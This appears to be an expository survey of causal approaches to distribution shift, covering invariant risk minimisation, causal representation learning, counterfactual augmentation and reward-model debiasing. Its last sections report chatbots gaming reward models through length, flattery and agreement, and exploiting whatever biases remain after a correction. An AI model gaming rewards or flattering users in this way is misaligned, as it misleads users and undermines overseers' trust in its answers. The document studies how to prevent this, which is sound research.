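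For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. The diabetes task had 25 columns. Four, including education and former smoking, went into a strict causal set because they almost certainly affect diabetes and it is hard to argue that diabetes affects them. A wider set of 17 also included columns such as obesity, which may both affect diabetes and be affected by it. Another six, including high blood pressure, were probably consequences of diabetes. They then trained many types of model on each set and chose the settings using validation data from the training environments.

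In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the columns were more accurate than models trained on only the causal ones, in both familiar and new environments. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the strict causal set for predicting deaths in hospital had only 5 of the 7,491 columns. More importantly, the causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others when tested in a new environment. Adding consequences of the target to the causal set improved accuracy there. Eight of the tasks had enough training environments to test invariant risk minimisation and related methods, which typically did about as well as standard models trained on the causal or wider sets. Invariant causal prediction and other algorithms that search for causes either failed to run or found sets no better than the wider one.

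These results do not contradict the theory, as Nastl and Hardt point out. In theory, a predictor based on the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the other variables, provided that the table records all the direct causes and the equation for the target never changes. Real tables rarely record all the direct causes, and real changes may be too mild for the worst case to matter, as in the anchor regression example. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets on which these methods perform better.

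In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks where the causal models had lost by the most. They compared how much each column's relation to the target changed between environments. It changed the most for many of the supposedly causal columns, including race in the income task and age in a task about public health insurance, and hardly changed for many of the other columns. The causal models had therefore kept unstable columns and discarded stable ones. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the columns had been wrongly sorted into causal and non-causal, or that unrecorded confounders were present.

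They also simulated a case in which the causal model should win. In a simplified version with one feature of each kind, the target is

y = x + s·r + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. The number s is 1 in training and may change afterwards. A model that learned to use both features has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and one that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2, so the full model wins. If s becomes −1, they are 5 and 2. The two models tie at s = 0.5, so the relation between r and y has to lose half its strength before it pays to drop r.

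Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but if this formula is read as a structural equation, r is also a cause of y. The simulation actually compares a stable feature with an unstable one. This supports their broader point that causal knowledge is more than a rule for selecting columns. It is less useful to a developer, who usually can't measure which relations will change until data from the new environment arrive. Nastl and Hardt's sorting is probably close to what a careful developer would do before then.

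### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that ordinary training often learns the right features as well as the wrong ones, but gives the right ones too little weight in the last layer. The comparisons above, however, rest on the assumption that a biased prediction is a sign that the model has learned the wrong features. One of the paper's tests used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background usually matched the bird. After training a network in the ordinary way, the researchers refitted only its last layer on a small set of pictures where each combination of bird and background was equally common. The background doesn't predict the bird in that set, so the new last layer should give it little weight.

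This simple procedure matched or outperformed much more complex methods on standard tests of spurious correlation. It can't work if the earlier layers recorded only the background. It also requires someone to know which feature is spurious and to label it in at least a small set of examples. Invariant risk minimisation requires only that someone know which environment each example came from.

### Shortcuts in text classification

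The most detailed recent test of that advantage, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), also trains only a last layer. It uses DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model that turns each text into 768 numbers, and leaves it unchanged. The test fits one linear layer on top, either by ordinary training or by the IRMv1 objective, so any difference between the two must come from how they weight the same features.

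There were three tasks: judging whether Amazon book reviews were helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Grunenwald and colleagues created a shortcut in each task in three ways:

- **A word that depends on the label.** They inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels, which made the real content less useful.
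- **A confounder.** A hidden variable changed some of the training labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misrepresented this variable in 1% of texts in one environment, 10% in the other and all of them in the test.
- **Selective recording.** They inserted nothing but kept mostly texts that fitted a pattern, such as long romances and short thrillers. The pattern held for 70% and 90% of the training texts and for none of the test texts.

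The table gives accuracy in the test environment, first for ordinary training and then for invariant risk minimisation.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-dependent word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selective recording | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

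Invariant risk minimisation did better in all nine cases, but scored 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. When label-dependent words were added to book reviews, its accuracy was still 9 points lower in the test than on data like the training data, so it probably still made some use of the words. Two environments may have been enough because each experiment had only one planted shortcut, which fits the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

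These results should be discounted somewhat. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, and that kind of help decided the outcome for Colored MNIST in DomainBed. The flipped labels also affected the comparison. When no labels were flipped in the search for λ, ordinary training scored 80.7% on news with label-dependent words, while invariant risk minimisation scored 73.3% with the λ they later adopted. In the same search, ordinary training did better in every confounder case, which conflicts with the main results and with the paper's description of the search. The confounder results therefore deserve less weight than the other six.

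A further experiment used a bias already in the data. Models had to tell two professions apart from short biographies, where one profession was mostly men and the other mostly women. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of them in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test, every person had the less usual gender for their profession. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with invariant risk minimisation.

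The improvement varied a lot between pairs of professions. For physicians and nurses, accuracy rose from 35% to 84%. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8% to 47%, which is still worse than guessing, so the classifier still relied heavily on gender. DistilBERT represents these two professions very similarly, which leaves little besides gender to separate them. When Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier on six professions from different fields, ordinary training alone reached 71% on the reversed data, although they ran this test only once.

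Bias from actors' names was harder to remove. Here, 5% of film reviews in the training data had an actor's name replaced, mostly with Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. When the name contradicted the review, the model with ordinary training was right 57% of the time, and the model trained with invariant risk minimisation (λ = 100) was right 67% of the time. But invariant risk minimisation also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 76% to 72%.

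The average effect of a misleading name fell from 19 points to 5, partly because two opposite errors offset each other. Putting Morgan Freeman into a negative review still lowered accuracy by 15 points, while putting Adam Sandler into a positive one now raised it by 5. The penalty had undercorrected for Freeman and overcorrected for Sandler. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT had already learned different associations with the two actors, so a single λ could not suit both.

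### When the methods have helped

Invariance methods beat ordinary training most clearly when the shortcut's strength differed between training environments and the shortcut later reversed. In the text experiments, test accuracy tended to rise as the difference in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments grew. Natural divisions of the data often lack such a difference. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where treating genres of writing as environments helped little. Environments that researchers built to differ in a known bias worked better.

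How much reversal justifies the cost can be worked out from the nine text cases. Suppose some future texts resemble the training data and the rest resemble the reversed test data. Invariant risk minimisation then has the higher overall accuracy once the reversed share exceeds

cost on familiar data / (cost on familiar data + gain on reversed data).

For label-dependent words in film plots, removing the shortcut lowered accuracy by 2.2 points where the shortcut held and raised it by 58.1 points where it reversed, so removing it improves overall accuracy if the shortcut reverses in at least 4% of cases. For selective recording in news, the loss was 4.5 points and the gain 8.0, so the shortcut has to reverse in at least 36% of cases. A developer who expects the shortcut to keep working in nearly all future cases would lose accuracy by removing it, though there may be other reasons to do so,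 as with gender in hiring.

The relation worth keeping must also be stable across environments, and it can change even when the texts don't. Suppose a certain plot description is three times as likely for a thriller as for a romance. If half of all films are thrillers and the rest are romances, a film with that description has a 75% chance of being a thriller. If only a tenth are thrillers, the chance is 25%. No single predictor gives the right probability in both settings, so a penalty that favours one can discard useful evidence. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

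## Can hidden causes be recovered from raw data?

Searching for stable relations works best when the data already contain variables that could be causes, such as age, income or the dose of a drug. A photograph contains only pixel values. Methods for causal representation learning look for the causes behind such data. They assume that latent variables Z, linked by a structural causal model, produce the observations X through a mixing function g, so that X = g(Z). For a photograph of an animal, Z might include the kind of animal, its position and the lighting, and g would be the process that turns these into pixels. The learner is given only X and has to recover both Z and the causal links between the variables in Z.

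Recovering hidden causes is more ambitious than invariant risk minimisation, which needs only the features that predict one chosen answer. If it worked on biased hiring data, a developer could find the latent variable that corresponds to an applicant's sex, trace its effects on the other variables and compute decisions without them. But several versions of the latent variables Z may explain the same data equally well.

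### Why passive data do not determine the causes

Suppose that two things vary in a set of pictures, the size of a ball (Z₁) and the brightness of a lamp (Z₂). They are independent, and each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables by rotating the first two through 45 degrees:

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and U₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2.

U₁ and U₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance implies independence, so they have exactly the same joint distribution as size and brightness. They also contain the same information, since Z₁ = (U₁ + U₂)/√2 and Z₂ = (U₁ − U₂)/√2. A learner can therefore build a mixing function that takes U₁ and U₂ as inputs and produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle, so more pictures will not help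 the learner identify the original variables.

The two versions differ once somebody intervenes. Turning up the lamp by one unit changes only Z₂ among the Z variables, but it raises U₁ by 0.71 and lowers U₂ by 0.71. A system that had learned U₁ and U₂ would have no single variable for the lamp.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that, if the mixing is linear, the problem disappears when the hidden variables are independent and not Gaussian. For example, two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on its corner and the new coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum the other has to be zero. The learner can therefore find the correct rotation by looking for coordinates that are independent. Independent component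 analysis, an older method for the special case in which the hidden variables have no causal links, is based on this idea.

When causes are mixed nonlinearly, independence is no longer enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. From any two variables, it is possible to construct a third that is independent of the first. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. Height and this percentile could therefore pass as two independent causes that determine height and weight. So could weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*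 (2018) calls this an absurd case, since any observed variable could count as an independent component.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any set of two or more independent continuous latent variables, infinitely many transformations make every new variable depend on every old one without changing the joint distribution. This holds even if the variables are not Gaussian, because one can stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate the set, and then undo the stretching.

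The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the result more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. Invariant risk minimisation had a similar difficulty in DomainBed, where choosing its settings well required data from the test environment.

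### Intervening on one hidden cause at a time

Interventions can provide the missing information. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) analyses the case where both the causal links and the mixing are linear. Its smallest example has two latent variables, Z₁ and Z₂. For illustration, Z₂ could be inflammation and Z₁ the level of iron in the blood.

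Inflammation lowers iron, so Z₁ = −Z₂ + N, where N is the part of the iron level that inflammation does not explain. Z₂ and N are independent and have variance 1. A machine gives two readings, each a mixture of the two quantities:

- X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂
- X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Substituting the first equation into these gives X₁ = −2N + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2N − 3Z₂. The readings therefore also fit a model in which N and Z₂ are independent causes with no causal link between them. Squires and colleagues show that passive data from a linear model always allow such an alternative. Adding a second dataset, from patients on a drug that makes inflammation vary less, does not rule out the alternative here, because the drug changes Z₂ in the same way in both models.

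A third dataset settles the question. Suppose doctors set each patient's iron level at random, with variance 1, regardless of inflammation. This is a perfect intervention, which removes the influence of a variable's usual causes but may leave the variable random. The three datasets have these variances and covariances:

| Dataset | Variance of X₁ | Covariance | Variance of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients | 20 | −16 | 13 |
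| Inflammation varies less | 8 | −7 | 6.25 |
| Doctors set iron at random | 8 | −6 | 5 |

The learner can now recover the hidden variables without being told which one changed in which dataset:

1. Write each row of the table as a covariance matrix, invert it, and subtract the inverse for ordinary patients. For the second dataset, all four entries of the difference are 3. Both rows are multiples of (1, 1), so a single combination of the readings, X₁ + X₂, accounts for the whole change. This combination equals Z₂.
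2. For the third dataset, the rows of the difference are (−2, −2.5) and (−2.5, −3), which are not multiples of each other. This happens only if the variable that changed has a cause.
3. The intervention made that variable independent of its cause. In the third dataset, the combination that is uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ is X₁ + 2X₂, which equals 2Z₁.
4. Among ordinary patients, X₁ + 2X₂ falls by 2 on average when X₁ + X₂ rises by 1. This is the original effect of −1, measured in units half as large.

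The units and numbering of the variables remain arbitrary. The variables also have no labels such as "iron", so a person still has to work out what each one means.

Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with ordinary data, is enough in every linear model of this kind, and that fewer are not enough in the worst case. If the doctors had only weakened the effect of inflammation on iron (a soft intervention), step 3 would have failed, because the two would not have been independent in any dataset. The learner would know which variable came first but could not distinguish iron from iron plus some multiple of inflammation.

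For nonlinear mixing, the known results generally require more than for linear mixing. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that one ordinary dataset and two different perfect interventions on each latent variable are sufficient.

### Environments, paired views and time order

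Biologists can sometimes come close to such interventions, for instance by exposing cells to molecules that each disrupt a single mechanism. Nobody can do this to the hidden causes of web pages that people have already written. Pages from different websites or years differ, but usually in many ways at once. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker kinds of extra information.

| Extra information | Main assumptions | What can be recovered | What remains ambiguous |
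|---|---|---|---|
| Many environments | Smooth, invertible mixing; Gaussian noise added to each latent variable; large enough differences between environments | All causal links | Each variable may be mixed with some of its direct causes |
| Paired views of the same case | Each view is an invertible function of some of the latent variables | The variables that the views share, as one block | How to divide the block into variables |
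| Time order, with known interventions | Causes act only from one time step to the next | A group of numbers for each cause | How the numbers in a group encode the cause |

The theorem in the first row is from *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The learner does not need to know what changed between environments, and several latent variables may change together, through soft or perfect interventions. However, the theorem requires many environments. For five latent variables that all have direct links to one another, the first of its two conditions on variety requires 21, and the second requires more. Chen and colleagues need only as many environments as there are latent variables, but they assume linear links, linear mixing, mostly non-Gaussian noise and a known number of latent variables.

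In both results, a recovered variable may still contain any of its direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. Suppose sex influences which degree applicants take and also directly influences every variable that the degree affects. The recovered "degree" variable may then be a mixture of degree and sex, so deleting the separate variable for sex would not remove sex from the decision.

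The paired-views method compares two recordings of the same scene, such as one from a camera and one from a light sensor. Anything that can be computed from each recording on its own must come from causes that affect both. If those shared causes are the brightness levels of a red, a green and a blue lamp, the learner can recover the three together but can't necessarily tell them apart. The method also doesn't reveal causal links.

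Time order helps because a hidden variable often has its own pattern of change. In *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes a 2016 method as the first he and Morioka developed that provably recovers independent components from nonlinear mixtures. It uses the components' structure over time. Later methods also allow causal links between the components. One of them, CITRIS, needs a record of which variable somebody intervened on at each step, which is much more than an ordinary video provides.

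### Hidden causes with only a few possible values

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) studies latent variables that take only a few values, such as whether a student has mastered a skill or a patient has a disease. It proves that a single passive dataset, without interventions or data from multiple environments, can determine the latent variables, their joint distribution and which measurements each one affects, leaving only the numbering of the variables undetermined. The result holds except for parameter values that have probability zero.

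This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which concerns continuous variables and unrestricted mixing. A yes-or-no variable cannot be rotated by a few degrees. The result also requires the pattern of measurements to be sparse, as in an exam where each question tests only a few skills. The measurements must also be independent of one another once the latent variables are fixed. This assumption fails if two questions share a confusing diagram that is not among the latent variables.

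Passive data still leave some causal directions undetermined. If two skills tend to occur together, a model in which the first helps students learn the second fits the data exactly as well as a model with the direction reversed. The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose can therefore narrow the links only to a set of graphs that imply the same independences. A developer who wants to know whether a protected characteristic influenced a qualification or the other way round would need outside knowledge, such as which came first.

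### A test with real light

Most tests of these methods use simulated data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. On real data, the true causes are usually unknown, so nobody can check the answer. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided both problems with a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Five settings serve as the hidden causes: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue components and the angles of two polarising filters. The researchers controlled these settings by computer, so they had real images with known causes.

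The researchers tested three methods and repeated each test on images from a noise-free simulator. An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels reliably predicted all five settings from new images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

**Interventions.** The first method assumes linear links between the causes but allows nonlinear mixing. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from the ordinary setting and 10,000 from an intervention on each cause. The average correlation between the recovered and true causes was 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones, where five random starts gave very different causal graphs. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image, but the real lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that this noise probably caused the failure.

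**Paired views.** The second method recovered the three colours from the camera images and light sensors, even though the light sensors violated one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles from the images and angle sensors. This should have been easier, because each angle sensor measures its angle almost directly. The part of the network that processed images had not learned to extract the angles. Results were about the same on simulated images, so noise was not the main problem.

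**Time order.** CITRIS failed on both real and simulated images. Each group of numbers it learned should have predicted its own cause with a score near 1 and the other causes with a score near 0. Scores for the group's own cause averaged 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones, while the highest scores for the wrong causes averaged 0.62 and 0.64. Gamella and colleagues left out the original work's model-selection step because it requires knowing the true causes.

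These results do not refute the theorems, and three methods are a small sample, partly chosen because their code was available. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out that other network designs or more data would have made the second and third methods work. Because they generated the causes artificially, the test also does not show whether causes in the world follow the assumed equations. But the tunnel is far simpler than a collection of web photographs, so failure here is a bad sign for harder cases. The ordinary network's success also suggests that a developer who can label a hidden cause should probably just train on the labels.

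### From unlimited data to large models

An identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect search for the best-fitting model. With finite data, a wrong version of Z may fit almost as well as the right one. Squires and colleagues give an idea of how much data may be needed. They fitted their linear model to part of a dataset of 90,000 lung cancer cells covering 83 mutations of one gene; the part they used included ten of those mutations. They then simulated new data from the fitted model and tested whether their method could recover the model. Because the effects in this model were weaker than in their earlier simulations, they used samples of 1 million to 100 million simulated cells.

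Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, note that researchers have studied estimation from finite, noisy samples much less than identifiability. Their method for such estimation was more accurate than the alternatives they tried on simulated and partly simulated data. But it assumes linear mixing and requires the user to know the target of every intervention and the causal graph, which in many applications is what the user hopes to learn.

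The training task matters too. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined causal constraints with several common tasks, such as reconstructing an input or predicting a masked part of it. On CausalVerse, a benchmark for these methods, the effect of a constraint depended strongly on the task. The theorems don't help much in choosing a task, since they usually compare models that already fit the data perfectly.

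Recovering Z also doesn't guarantee correct predictions under new conditions. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models can agree on every condition in the training data and disagree on others, unless the assumptions connect the old conditions to the new ones. For example, data on two drugs given separately can determine the effect of giving both only with an assumption about how the drugs combine, such as that they do not interact.

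All of these difficulties arise together in large language models. The researchers knew that the light tunnel had five causes, but nobody knows how many causes lie behind the text on the web, and hardly any of that text comes from a controlled intervention on one of them. Chen and colleagues have applied their linear method to language models, encouraged by evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. That may help people interpret a trained model, but a direction that corresponds to a concept is not necessarily a cause of what the text describes. Bengio and colleagues propose treating the truth of a statement as a latent variable, but they too need something other than a large number of statements to determine which latent variable is the truth.

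## Does training on counterfactual examples remove a bias?

A person can often change one of the hidden causes of a text by hand, even if no algorithm can recover them. For example, an editor who turns a hostile film review into an admiring one and leaves the rest alone has in effect intervened on the reviewer's opinion. Counterfactual data augmentation adds such edited examples to the training data. It can weaken a bias considerably, but the result depends on what the editors change and which features someone decides should matter.

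### Two ways to edit a review

An editor can make a counterfactual example by changing the feature that should matter and flipping the label, or by changing a feature that should not matter and keeping the label.

| What changes | Original | Edited version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion | "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", 3 stars | "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie", 8 stars | Negative becomes positive |
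| The actor | "Adam Sandler is a joy to watch" | "Hugh Grant is a joy to watch" | Stays positive |

Both edits work by evening out the counts. Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 training reviews, 70 negative and 30 positive, so a model learns to treat it as a sign of a negative review. If editors reverse the opinion in all 100 reviews but keep the word, the original and edited reviews together contain 100 negative and 100 positive uses of "horror", and the word no longer predicts the opinion. The editors can do this without knowing that "horror" was a problem. To change the actor, they need to know that actors' names are a problem, because someone has to choose to vary them.

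Programs can make some of the edits that don't change the label, such as swapping "he" and "she" in sentences about doctors. Kaddour and colleagues describe a method that replaces a named entity with another of the same type. This method partly removed spurious links between the surrounding words and the label.

### The first experiments, 2019 to 2021

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) ran the best-known early test of label-flipping edits in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid online workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews without making unnecessary changes, producing 1,707 training pairs. The table shows accuracy for a Bi-LSTM, a small network trained from scratch, and BERT, a language model pretrained on much more text.

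| Training data | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The Bi-LSTM trained only on the original reviews did little better than guessing on reviews edited to change the opinion and leave the rest the same. Adding edited reviews to the training data fixed this, while adding the same number of ordinary reviews hardly helped. With the edited reviews added, a simpler linear model also stopped using "horror" and "romantic" to predict the label. BERT had much less trouble with the edited reviews, even when trained only on the originals.

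The same pool of editors produced the test edits and the training edits, so testing on edited reviews favours models trained on edits. On a fairer test, using Amazon and Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, training on originals and edits beat training on the same number of originals alone in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Results were worse for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that edited examples were no more useful than the same number of ordinary ones and could make a model less robust on difficult cases.

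Joshi and He (2021) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Edits make every feature that the editors leave unchanged look irrelevant to the label, whether or not it is spurious. Suppose a picture shows two children eating pizza, and the sentence to judge is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so it seems irrelevant, just as "horror" did. But the number of children does matter, and a model trained on such pairs may miss the error in "The three children near the lady are eating something".

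Joshi and He confirmed this by training models on one type of edit at a time. A model trained on sentences where editors had only inserted words reached 79% accuracy on new examples of that type, while a model trained on ordinary data reached 75%. On sentences where editors had added or removed a negation, the first model scored 55% and the model trained on ordinary data scored 69%. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset, even when the number of examples stayed the same.

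The edits also strengthened an existing bias. In the original data, words such as "not" were already associated with contradictions, and editors often used them to create new ones. On examples that contained a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 63% after training on ordinary data and 56% after training on edited data. The models were small by current standards, and the benefit of editing seemed to shrink with better pretraining. But the cancelling happens in the data, so a larger model does not automatically avoid it.

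### Enforcing invariance without edited texts

Editing text is expensive, and some attributes are hard to edit. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what the label-keeping edits are supposed to achieve and derive a condition that a developer can enforce without them. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if an unwanted attribute Z, such as film genre, had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

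f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody observes both versions of a text, so a developer cannot directly check whether a predictor is invariant to Z. An invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the text that Z does not affect, and the causal structure shows how W and Z should be related in ordinary data. A developer therefore needs a record of Z for each text but data from only one environment, whereas methods that search for stable relations need data from several.

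| Causal direction | Example | Link between W and Z | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text causes label | People read a review and vote on whether it is helpful | W → label ← confounder → Z | Independent of Z |
| Label causes text | A reviewer's rating shapes what they write | W ← label ← confounder → Z | Independent of Z among texts with the same label |

When the text causes the label, W and Z both help predict the label but are unrelated to each other. Looking only at texts with the same label would make W and Z related, as selective recording did in the hospital example. When the label causes the text, W and Z are related because both depend on the label or its causes. Looking only at texts with the same label removes that relation.

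Enforcing the wrong independence condition penalises a predictor that is already invariant. Suppose we predict ratings from reviews, where the rating causes the text, and 80 of 100 comedies but only 40 of 100 horror films have positive ratings. A perfect predictor that ignores genre will call 80 comedies and 40 horror films positive. Its predictions are therefore not independent of genre, even though genre influences none of them. To satisfy the condition, a predictor has to call equally many films positive in both genres, which means at least 40 errors in 200 reviews. One way to do that is to mark comedies down for being comedies, which makes the predictor depend on genre.

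The opposite mistake is possible with votes on helpfulness. Suppose book reviews are all positive and clothing reviews all negative, half of each are detailed, and book buyers vote more generously. Readers find 45 of 50 detailed book reviews and 25 of 50 short ones helpful, compared with 25 of 50 and 5 of 50 for clothing. A predictor based only on detail treats both groups alike. But among the reviews readers found helpful, it labels 45 of 70 book reviews (64%) and 25 of 30 clothing reviews (83%) as helpful. Enforcing independence given the label would penalise this difference and push the predictor away from the right answer.

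The causal direction between text and label does not always settle which condition is correct. If the text causes the label, but selective recording rather than a confounder links the label to Z, the correct condition can be that the prediction is independent of Z given the label. Veitch and colleagues also point out that when Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the two conditions match common definitions of fairness. Independence is demographic parity, and independence given the label is equalised odds.

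They tested both conditions with BERT, adding a penalty for differences between the distributions of predictions at different values of Z. In one test, the model predicted whether a product review was about clothing, and Z was whether the review was favourable. Because the product affects the text, the right condition is that predictions are independent of Z given the label. Enforcing this made predictions less sensitive to swapped adjectives, while enforcing independence without conditioning on the label made them more sensitive than using no penalty. Even the right condition does not guarantee invariance, because it constrains the distribution of predictions rather than the prediction for each text.

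### Bias in human ratings

Chatbot developers face this problem when they train on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If raters favour long, flattering or neatly formatted answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the chatbot can raise its score without giving better answers.

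Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied both conditions above to reward models. To correct for length, they sorted answers into bins by length and penalised differences between the bins' reward distributions. An unconditional version compared all answers, while a conditional version compared preferred answers only with each other, and likewise rejected answers. The first column of results below shows the share of prompts for which all 50 sampled answers contained a planted phrase of agreement. The next three show accuracy at judging whether a review is positive, after the researchers tied positive reviews to a topic such as food. The last shows a discrimination score, where lower is better.

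| Reward model | Always agrees | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.7% | 70% | 74% | 67% | 0.121 |
| Conditional | 19.8% | 99% | 58% | 82% | 0.084 |
| Unconditional | 62.6% | 98% | 88% | 65% | 0.058 |

The reasoning of Veitch and colleagues can explain the first column. In each training pair, one answer contained the phrase "Yes, you are right", and 80% of the time it was the preferred, correct answer. A reward model that scored only correctness would therefore give answers with the phrase a higher average score. The unconditional penalty would discourage this, but the conditional penalty would not. Neither version was best throughout, however, and the conditional one lost 16 points of accuracy on IMDb. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

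The agreement test also doesn't show whether the penalty would stop a chatbot from endorsing users' mistakes. In the prompt template that Wang and colleagues describe, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is accurate. The result shows only that the penalty can remove a planted phrase.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, returned to edited examples, with a language model as the editor. Their method, Crome, has three steps:

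1. The language model lists the qualities that a good answer to the prompt should have, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one quality better or worse, and the better version counts as preferred.
3. The method also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. This is meant to teach the reward model to ignore differences in length and style.

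With a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier augmentation method, scored 82.5%. Most of the gain was in safety and reasoning. Crome had a higher average than RRM in all six combinations of base model and training format, but it scored up to 2.2 points lower on ordinary chat in five of them and up to 3.3 points lower on difficult chat in three. It also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change in a test that rewords inputs without changing their meaning.

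### What a correction can cost

Later studies suggest that correcting one bias often creates another problem. A longer answer is sometimes better, for instance when a user asks for a thorough explanation. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing corrections for length often improved accuracy where the better answer was shorter and reduced it where the better answer was longer. The paper reports that its method, which intervenes when the reward model is used rather than during training, avoids this drop in accuracy.

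*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which two other length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. It also argues that a chatbot trained against a corrected reward model will exploit the remaining biases more. If longer answers lose their advantage, flattery and a confident tone are the most likely substitutes, and a test that measures only length would still count the correction as a success.

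The bias towards flattery has been harder to remove than the bias towards length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them favoured agreement with the user, though the four recent models did so much less than the older one. This bias lies along the same direction as the reward in the models' internal activity, so subtracting that direction does not work well.

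### Who decides what is spurious?

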